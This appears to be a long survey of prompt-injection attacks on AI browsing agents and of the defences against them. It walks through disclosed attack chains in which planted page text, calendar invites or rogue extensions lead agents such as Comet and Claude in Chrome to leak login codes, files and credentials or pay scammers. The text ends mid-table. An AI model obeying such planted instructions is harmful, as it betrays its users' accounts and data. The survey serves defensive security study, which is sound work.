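# Defences against prompt injection in browsing agents and the security standards that may follow

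## What prompt injection is and why browsing agents are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction from its user or developer, and the model acts on it. With a simple chatbot, the result may be no worse than a strange answer. The risk is greater with a browsing agent, an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. It works inside the user's logged-in accounts, and strangers wrote much of what it reads. Perplexity's Comet, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and Google's Gemini in Chrome are commercial examples, and Browser Use is an open-source framework for building them.

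### How a browsing agent sees a page and acts on it

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current page and chooses an action based on what it observes and the user's goal, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. It then applies the action to the live page, which may open a dialog, submit data or load another page. It observes the result and repeats the process until it finishes the task, gets stuck or decides to stop. The model only produces text. The ordinary program code around it, called a harness, fetches the page, passes it to the model and carries out the action the model names. At every step the model works from its context, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a record of earlier pages and actions.

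Browsing agents receive web pages in several forms. Some receive page code, either the HTML or the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from the HTML. Others receive an accessibility snapshot, a compact text version of the page derived from the information browsers prepare for screen readers. The snapshot lists headings, links, buttons and fields, each with a label and a short reference, and the model clicks a button by naming its reference. Others work from screenshots and have to find the screen coordinates of their target. Some agents combine text and images.

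The form in which an agent receives a page affects what an attacker can get in front of the model and how often the model complies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from text may take in elements far below the visible part of the page, which an agent working from screenshots would have to scroll to find. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pages with planted instructions and asked for summaries. Compliance with those instructions reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was included.

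Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a pair of earphones. In an example from *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the shop's page has a heading with the product's name and its price of £79, a customer review, and the last digits of the user's saved card. Many such pages also carry an advertisement in a frame, which shows content from another company's server. A human shopper can tell these parts apart at a glance, but in an accessibility snapshot they are a few consecutive lines of text. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes an advertisement and the checkout button in this form as "both just text".

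### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting a similar cure for prompt injection. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label some of the tokens as data, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to treat them differently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) draws a parallel with computer memory, where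 a processor can refuse to execute anything stored in a region reserved for data, a protection that a model's context lacks.

Developers train models to rank the user's instructions above anything in a web page. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of text by how it sounds rather than by its label. They also found that this confusion predicts which attacks succeed, with success rates rising from 2% where the confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

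*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also gives a formal argument that training alone can never guarantee protection against prompt injection. It assumes that trusted instructions and outside content reach the model in a single stream of tokens, and that the system decides what counts as a command only from those tokens and the model's own computation. An attacker who can write into that stream could then, in principle, reproduce anything the model has learned to recognise as the mark of a genuine command. The theorem does not cover how often attacks succeed in practice, and training may make them rare. It also no longer applies once a trusted component outside the model records where each piece of text came from and controls which actions go ahead.

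Some researchers are trying to change the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that encodes data tokens differently from instruction tokens, whereas an ordinary model encodes both the same way. This makes it easier for the model to avoid confusing data with instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will. David C is more pessimistic and suspects that prompt injection may never be fully curable. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The shopping agent fits this description well, since it can use the saved card and the reviewer cannot.

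### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection first drew wide notice in September 2022, when *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) publicised examples by Riley Goodside. Goodside asked the model to translate a passage into French, but the model followed an instruction in the passage to do something else. This is called direct injection because the attacker types the prompt into the model, often to get round its restrictions or extract the developer's hidden instructions. Usually the only system at risk is the one the attacker is already using.

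In indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets someone else's system by planting instructions in content that an agent will read later, such as a web page, email or document. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the employer's screening model to approve it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023) and tested it on real products. Microsoft's Edge browser had a Bing Chat sidebar that could read the open page, and the researchers found that it followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the user. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The possible consequences they listed included data theft, fraud and messages that spread themselves from one email assistant to the next, and they expected the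 danger to grow as models acted with less supervision.

### Who attacks, and what they can do

Anthropic says browsing makes prompt injection worse because every page, advertisement and embedded document is a possible entry point, and because an agent that can navigate, fill in forms and download files gives an attacker many capabilities to misuse. Zverev and colleagues classify attackers by which part of the web each one controls.

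An attacker may own a whole site and control everything on it. The agent looking for earphones might open a fake shop, for example, or a page of supposed discounts. The attacker may also be an ordinary user of a trustworthy site, such as a customer who posts a review. Such a user can usually add only text or images, because a competent site operator strips out anything that would run as code. Finally, the attacker may control a third-party frame, such as the advertisement beside the product. The browser keeps the frame's code away from the rest of the shop's page, but an agent may still read the text in the frame.

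Third parties also supply web content outside frames. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and a median of 66 third parties per site among the thousand most popular sites. Many supply scripts that write directly into the shop's own page, and the browser then treats the result as the shop's content. The operator often does not know in advance what will appear. Untrusted content, meaning anything on a page that the operator cannot vouch for, therefore includes more than reviews and visible advertisements.

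All three attackers can try to cause two kinds of harm, unauthorised actions and data leaks, which Microsoft (2025) also names when describing its own defences. A planted instruction in the review might get the agent to order a different product on the saved card. It might also get the agent to type the user's address or card details into a form that the attacker can read. Both harms are more serious when the agent is logged in to the user's accounts. Zverev and colleagues call an action consequential when it can use the authority of the user's account, as a purchase, a message or a deletion does.

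Planted text can change what an agent does without containing a command. If the user has told the agent to buy only well-reviewed earphones, a false review may be enough to change what it buys. Zverev and colleagues call this data injection and test it separately, because a model that refuses every planted command can still act on false information.

### The same-origin policy and how agents get around it

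Browsers have dealt with hostile pages for decades, and their main protection rests on the idea of an origin. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, the internet standard on the subject, defines it as the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give examples, all compared with the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html`:

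| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different scheme, and so a different default port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Different host name |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | No | Different port |

The same-origin policy stops scripts from one origin reading data that belongs to another. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the standard that browsers follow, gives the example of a bank's page that tries to inspect a charity's page and gets a security error from the browser. An origin may still display another's page in a frame, and may generally send information to another origin.

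The same-origin policy governs scripts, so a person who chooses to copy an address from an email into a shop's order form breaks no rule. A browsing agent can make the same transfer by reading the email in one tab, keeping the text in its context, and typing it into a page in another. The browser receives ordinary input, and no script has read anything across origins. The policy is technically intact, but software is now moving data between sites, and nobody is necessarily watching. Wang and colleagues call these transfers violations of the policy. That stretches the term, but they have a point, since the policy was meant to stop automated transfers that the user had not authorised. Such transfers can also happen without an attacker. An agent asked to summarise a page and post the summary there may include private text from another site's frame.

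Several groups have proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents, but origins are a coarse unit for this. The review and the saved card both belong to the shop's origin, so a rule based only on origins cannot separate them. Barth described a similar problem in 2011 with universities that host every student's pages under one host name, and called the size of the origin unit partly a historical accident.

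In Iqbal's analysis, agents also weaken two other protections. Sites remove executable code from user contributions such as reviews, leaving text that is harmless to a browser, but an agent can still cause harm by following malicious instructions in that text. Browsers also rely on a person being present. They require a real click before a page can open a pop-up, ask before sharing the camera or location, and show the site's address at the top of the window. These checks lose much of their value when an agent does the clicking.

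Brave, a browser company, demonstrated such an attack on a released product, Comet, in *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, 20 August 2025). A user opened a Reddit post in Comet and pressed the button to summarise the page. A comment on the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, read the code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could then have taken over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after pressing the button, and the attacker needed only the ability to comment on the post.

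Chaikin and Kaul Sahib traced the fault to Comet passing page text to its model without separating it from the user's request. They had reported it on 25 July. Perplexity's first fix, made within two days, was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability had been fixed, but after publication Brave added that it was still not fully fixed. Brave was building a rival assistant at the time. The demonstration showed that a comment on one site could trigger actions on two others, but a single demonstration cannot show how often such an attack would work.

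### How researchers describe and measure defences

Defences against prompt injection fall into two groups. A probabilistic defence is a trained model or filter that makes a successful attack less likely but still possible, such as a classifier that scans the shop's reviews for planted instructions. A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, the harness might refuse to submit any payment until the user has approved it. Such a rule can still fail if its assumptions are wrong, as when the software does not recognise that a click is a payment. David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, and Microsoft uses both kinds.

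The usual measure of security is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. The choice of unit greatly affects the figure. For Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, Anthropic reported a rate of 1.4% per attempt with its newest safeguards in Chrome, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If attempts were independent, which is a simplification, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be about 76%. Zverev and colleagues count scenarios instead. Their undefended agents failed in 58% to 98% of the 50 scenarios with planted instructions, depending on the model. However, their experiment let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as the planted text reached it. It measures whether anything stops the attack after the model has been fooled, so the two sets of figures should not be compared.

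A rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence, as a real attacker would. A filter that stops every item on a fixed list of known attacks may do badly against new wording. Ye and colleagues cite a study of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Milad Nasr and colleagues, 2025), for the finding that human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

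Security figures mean little without the task completion rate, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent finishes correctly. An agent that refuses to open web pages is safe from injections in them, but it can't do its job. Less extreme restrictions can also prevent agents from completing tasks. Of the 56 ordinary tasks in Zverev and colleagues' benchmark, 22 require the agent to carry information from one origin to another, for instance to check a discount on one site against the regular price on a second. An agent banned from making such transfers could complete at most 61% of the tasks.

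## What attacks on released browsers and on the open web have shown

Securing a browsing agent requires a threat model, which describes who might attack the agent, by what route, and for what gain. The routes differ between products because developers have made very different choices about what an agent may read and where it may send that information.

### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. They put simple test pages on two domains, opened them in each browser and typed the same requests by hand. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. They call Claude in Chrome by its other name, Claude for Chrome.

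| Agent | Reads frames from another origin | Reads tabs from another origin | Types into a page at the user's request | Reads a masked password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
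| ChatGPT Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat history | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four agents in the table can read another origin's frame and type into a page, so an injection that fooled one of them could make it copy text from one origin into a form belonging to another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. A hostile page took text from a frame it had embedded, and a hostile frame took text from the page around it, as an advertisement might take the contents of an email. The second attack is more worrying because existing restrictions already keep most private content out of other sites' frames.

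The researchers tried only a crude injection, in which the user asks the agent to do whatever the page instructs. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Gemini, Claude and Comet refused. The University of Washington announced that four of the seven browsers create ways round the same-origin policy, but the researchers demonstrated this only in Atlas and inferred it for the other three. The inferences are reasonable, since only the model's training stopped the attack and a subtler one might have got past it. Firefox's AI Mode had firmer protection. When the user pressed a button, it sent the model the text of the main page but left out frames, and it could not act on the page.

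Claude in Chrome was the only agent that would run its own JavaScript in a page, even inside a frame from another origin. It is a browser extension with permission to access every site, whereas browser makers built the other agents into their browsers. Code running in a page can do far more than click and type. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users particularly against this tool.

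Information also moved between origins through chat history. When the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, it combined facts from pages it had seen in several conversations. A hostile page could add a false fact to that history without containing any command. In the researchers' example, an agent visits a phishing site that gives a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent may recognise the fraud at the time but still repeat the number weeks later.

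The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a complete injection attack, and the university later said that Perplexity had declined it too. Anthropic and Firefox never answered. Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, helped fund the work through gifts. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes similar thefts but doesn't name the affected products because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Wang and colleagues have since built SOPBench, a benchmark to measure such transfers systematically.

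### Planted instructions on the open web

Laboratory tests cannot show how often an agent will meet a planted instruction, so Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles that merely quoted such phrases. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

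Site operators had written 81% of these injections. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and other user contributions. The proportions change when counted by host, because one operator can put the same line on thousands of pages. Injections in user contributions turned up on 81 of the 285 hosts. The count by host is probably the better guide for an agent that visits many different sites, and it suggests that injections from hostile reviewers are less marginal than the 2% share implies.

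Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They sorted the injections by aim, and some fell into more than one category. About 58% were meant to disrupt the model, typically by demanding random numbers or endless text. About 27% forbade the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 20% were meant to make bots reveal themselves. About 10% promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 injections were meant to extract secrets. Most of the targets were crawlers and scrapers that collect pages in bulk, so much of this material is part of a dispute over data collection and is not aimed at browsing agents.

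About 70% of the injections were in places that a browser does not display, such as the headers sent with a page, so an agent working from screenshots or accessibility snapshots would not normally receive them. Models rarely obey the injections that do reach them, as the figures in the previous section showed, although in six of the 5,200 trials the model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. Those trials also gave the models nothing to click or buy.

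The prevalence figure is probably an underestimate, because the search relied on known phrases, mostly in English, and Common Crawl holds little from behind a login. Attackers can also hide planted text from the crawler by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents. Those trying to steal from a browsing agent have good reason to do this, so the worst injections may be the most undercounted. The number of injections may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025.

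Reports of attempted fraud have begun to appear. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, drew on the company's monitoring of web traffic in March 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the researchers documented 22 techniques for building injections. They also found what they believe is the first live attempt to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer.

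*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a scam aimed at agents that can make payments. The attacker built a page of fake documentation for programming software and filled it with keywords so that it would rank high in search results. Text hidden from human readers told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error. The page offered payment by card or in cryptocurrency and displayed a worthless key after a transfer. Zscaler linked ten code repositories to similar sites. It also built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested the agent on the page with each of 26 models. Four of them paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

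The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount requested on the page, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier schemes. The page was live and deceived some models in a test, but there is no confirmed case of an agent paying the attacker.

A second site in Zscaler's report imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained text instructing models to treat it as the genuine address. None of the 26 models was fooled when the agent could compare the fake with the real DeBank site. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when other web sources were available but the real site was not, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only the fake. Agents are evidently harder to fool when they check a site against an independent source than when they judge it by its own text.

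### Attacks disclosed against named products

Security firms have published a series of attacks on released products since Brave's demonstration against Comet in August 2025. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed a group of them, named PleaseFix, in March 2026. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes one that starts with a calendar invitation. The top of the invitation looks ordinary, but the attacker has planted instructions far below, where few people would scroll. When the user asks Comet to accept the meeting, the agent reads the whole entry, goes to the attacker's site and picks up further instructions. In the demonstration, Comet then browsed the files on the user's computer, opened one containing dummy passwords and sent the contents to the attacker inside a web address. The user did nothing after the first request. In one version Comet issued a warning, but only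 after it had sent the data.

A related attack exploited Comet's ability to operate a password manager the user is signed in to. According to Zenity, an attacker could steal individual passwords or take over the whole 1Password account. 1Password said the root cause was in Comet rather than in its own software.

Zenity reported the attack on local files on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and delivered a deterministic fix on 23 January 2026 to stop the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. Four days later Zenity found that a different form of address bypassed the fix and led to the same files. Perplexity closed that route on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed the repair two days later, 114 days after its first report.

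In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published an attack called BioShocking that worked on six tools. The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page, and the puzzle rewards wrong answers. Once the agent is acting as if the usual rules don't apply, the puzzle's next step is to copy text from a linked page, which is a private code repository in the user's GitHub account. Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma all copied login credentials from a test file there and handed them over.

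LayerX reported the problem to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October 2025, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. By LayerX's account, only one of the six vendors, OpenAI, had a working fix eight months after the first report. Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three never responded.

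*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four pieces of research on attacking AI agents that appeared within about ten days in July. One concerned planting false information in an agent's memory. Another, by Manifold Security, concerned attacking Claude in Chrome through other browser extensions. These extensions had once been able to send Claude any request, a flaw known as ClaudeBleed. In May, Anthropic limited them to a fixed set of built-in tasks, which are supposed to start when the user clicks. Manifold found that Claude did not check whether the click was real, so a rogue extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document.

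This happens without the user's approval, as IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) describes, only if the user has turned on the "Act without asking" mode. In the default mode an approval box still appears, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, though a user may well approve a request that seems to come from Claude. Manifold reported its findings on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed the reports as resolved, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*. Manifold found the flaw still present eight versions later, in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July.

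In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that rogue extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. These attacks are harder to carry out than planting instructions in a comment, because the victim must first install the extension. But even an extension with permission to run on only one site can use every account the agent can reach by taking control of the agent.

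### How much weight the disclosures can bear

Security firms choose which attacks to publish, and failed attempts get no press coverage. Zenity refined its invitation on its own test account, with unlimited tries, until it worked reliably. A real attacker could do the same and then need only one attempt on the victim, so the method is realistic. But the demonstration doesn't give an attack success rate, and nobody can use it to rank browsers. LayerX's result of six out of six has the same limitation.

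The firms that report these attacks also sell defences against them, which gives them a motive to exaggerate the danger, though it doesn't make their demonstrations false. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post for business readers, describes the attack and then the company's own product. Zscaler's article ends with the names under which its platform detects the threat. The PleaseFix attack is among the best supported, because Perplexity reproduced it and changed its code in response.

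Other claims are disputed. SquareX, another security company, said that a hidden interface in Comet could let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Perplexity called this "entirely false" and said that the attack required developer mode, the user's consent and a manual installation. SquareX replied that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration, and that outside researchers had reproduced the attack. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims* reports both sides but does not establish which is right. If Perplexity did silently update Comet, SquareX's original claim would be very hard to check afterwards.

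Products change so quickly that even careful tests go out of date. Gemini gained the ability to type into pages during Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in their early trials but had stopped doing so by the official ones. Their table covers about two weeks in early 2026, so a defender should repeat the tests on the current version before relying on any of its results. A newer version does not necessarily fix a flaw, as the eight releases of Claude in Chrome show.

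There is little public evidence that these attacks have caused actual losses. Zenity and LayerX stole dummy credentials that they had planted, and the payments to the scammer Zscaler reported on have another likely explanation. Losses may also go unnoticed, because an agent acts through the user's own session and its actions look legitimate in the logs. The evidence of what attackers can do to these products is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how often they do it.

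### What a threat model has to cover

Anything the agent reads during a task can carry an attack, whether or not the user chose to open it. A stranger can put an invitation in a user's calendar, and a scammer can push a page up the search results. A list of trusted sites does not remove this risk, because the calendar is a trusted site. A rogue extension can forge a click, which a filter that scans pages for planted instructions will miss, so the agent also has to verify where each request came from.

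An attacker's potential gain depends on everything the agent can access. In the demonstrations, this included local files, a password manager and a private code repository, none of which the user's task required. A threat model should therefore start with an inventory of the accounts, files and payment methods the agent can use, including those nobody meant to give it.

Prompt injection can cause harm that continues after the session ends. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies agents that have only been asked to read something, and finds that text on a page can lead them to a consent screen on another site, where they grant access to the user's account. That access can continue after the agent has stopped. Attacks can also persist in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model by Forcepoint, a security company,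 in which hidden text on a page becomes a stored "fact" that the agent trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in agents' memory files can affect the current session and later ones, though results vary by system and model. Agents therefore have to treat their memory as untrusted content, even though they wrote it.

A threat model should also assume that some injections will fool the model, since attackers can test them in private on the same product. The important question is then what the agent can still do and whether anything stops it in time. Comet's late warning shows that detection is of little use after the data has left. The answer can also depend on a single setting. The same forged click brings up an approval box in one mode of Claude in Chrome but makes the agent silently read the user's email in the other,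 so a threat model has to specify the version and mode it describes.

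## Training the model and filtering pages to resist planted instructions

Some injections will reach the model, but developers can make them less likely to work. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three probabilistic defences that Google uses for Gemini in Chrome: the browser marks page text as data, Google trains the model on known attacks, and a classifier checks every page the agent sees.

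### Marking page text as data

In spotlighting, the developer changes how untrusted text looks and instructs the model never to obey text in that form. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so the marking is still present in the middle of a long page. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

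The researchers wrote 1,000 documents containing planted instructions to reply with a single keyword, and had models summarise them. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the planted instructions more than half the time, and telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models. They advise against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

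These results come from 2023 models and one simple kind of attack. Google later tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to the markers breaking up the planted instruction's tokens, which makes the model less likely to react to it. If that is right, the model has not really learned where the text came from, and the protection will be weaker in some languages.

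### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Training can make a model more likely to put its user's instructions ahead of those planted in a web page. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of text in a model's context: the developer's message first, then the user's, then the model's own earlier output, and last the results of tools, including web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them.

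To teach a model to ignore planted instructions while browsing, the OpenAI researchers trained a second model to plant them in search results, rewarding it when an attack worked. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the answer it would have given without the planted text. The model became more robust, including to kinds of attack left out of its training, though it sometimes refused harmless requests.

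Web pages don't fit this scheme well. Wallace and colleagues accept that an agent may properly follow a link that says "click here", but in their training data they treated every instruction on a website as hostile. A browsing agent can't do the same, because it couldn't complete an order if it ignored a checkout page's instruction to enter a postcode.

OpenAI has continued with the method in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between sources, generating new attacks during training, and raised its average score on 16 robustness benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Rankings with many levels of privilege are much harder for models. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicts among such levels, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved only 42.7% correctly. An agent in a shop may need such a ranking to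 weigh the operator's text against a customer's review and an advertisement.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses just two levels, prompt and data. Ordinary software separates them with reserved markers and deletes any copies of the markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge them. The researchers trained the model on examples whose data contained an extra instruction that the model had to ignore. Attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that uses the model's internal calculations to search for effective text still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

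*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, traced this weakness to the training objective. Let x be an input with a planted instruction, y the correct answer to the user, and z the answer the attacker wants. StruQ minimises −log p(y | x), which makes y more likely but does little to make z unlikely, because a language model has countless possible outputs and z can remain among the probable ones. SecAlign trains on x, y and z together, so that the model learns to prefer y to z. Most of the optimised attacks then succeeded less than 10% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) pointed out that the published attack success rates for StruQ and SecAlign rested mainly on one planted request, to print a fixed phrase, and both defences did much worse in its broader tests.

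A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn only what those attacks look like. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CODEL* by rewriting 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for banking, travel and office work. The new versions had the same goals but disguised the harmful step as a later part of a normal workflow. They succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, in 20.8% of scenarios, up from 6.2% for the originals.

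CoDeL trains an attacker and a defender in turn. In each round, a search program varies the point at which it plants an instruction, the approach and the wording. It favours attacks that succeed and whose effects take several steps to appear. The defending model then trains on the attacks that beat it. It gains 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying one out. A separate score rewards progress on the user's task, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

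On AgentDojo, this training cut the attack success rate of a small Qwen model from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of tasks it completed when not under attack from 63.2% to 77.9%. Two sets of adaptive attacks new to the model succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Both sets are built on AgentDojo, where the model had trained, and none of the tests involved a browser. *CoER* (2026), which also trains against an evolving attacker, reports a larger fall in adaptive attack success, from 41.3% to 0.2%. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning and says it rewards Claude for refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages.

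Such results may not carry over from one model to another. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that a strong adaptive attack succeeded 9.0% of the time against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with its method, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, and that the training caused little loss of usefulness. When Yang and colleagues applied SecOPD to their smaller Qwen model, it completed only 27% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was present, less than half the undefended model's rate.

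### Scanning each page while the agent plans

A model trained to resist planted instructions still reads them, whereas a classifier tries to find them before the agent acts on them. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz et al., 2025) describes a design from Perplexity in which developers mark every tool that can return untrusted content, such as the page reader or the email search. When one of these tools returns something, the system sends the classifier the raw text rather than a summary, which a planted instruction might have influenced.

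The classifier runs while the acting model plans its next step, which hides most of the delay. It splits long pages into pieces and flags the whole page if any piece is suspicious. The system then replaces the page with a notice describing what happened without repeating the attack, so the agent can change its plan. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower, more capable model. Chrome's classifier also runs during planning, and Parker says it prevents actions based on content it has flagged.

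To train and test classifiers, Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 pages. They took anonymised text from real websites, wrapped it in eight styles of HTML, and planted 11 types of attack in about half of the pages. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields, to both attacked and clean pages. Balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on attacked pages and on clean pages, fell from 90.2% with none of these features to 81.2% with three.

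The researchers compared models by F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. PromptGuard-2, a small open classifier, found only about 22% of the attacks and scored at most 0.36. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.86. Perplexity's own classifier scored 0.90, helped by training on pages from the same collection. It took less than a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. Attacks that used languages other than English were the hardest type to detect, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.0% across all models, compared with 85.0% for the easiest type.

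Invented attacks may differ from real ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the successor benchmark mostly from injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They started with 1.15 million pages that an existing classifier had flagged or that contained suspicious phrases. Three models judged each page twice, and a page needed four of the six votes to count as an attack. The researchers then rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy, left the injection unchanged, and made a clean copy of each page for comparison.

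The resulting collection has 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean counterpart. Of these, 32,187 carry injections from live websites and the rest come from BrowseSafe. The collection misses any attack subtle enough to escape both the original classifier and the phrase search, so the scores may overstate how well detectors work.

Chen and colleagues compared 16 existing models with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they trained on other pages from the collection. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for some of these models, with the share of clean pages wrongly flagged in brackets.

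| Detector | HTML | Markdown (simplified text) | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 (1.4%) | 93.3 (7.4%) | 93.0 (5.8%) |
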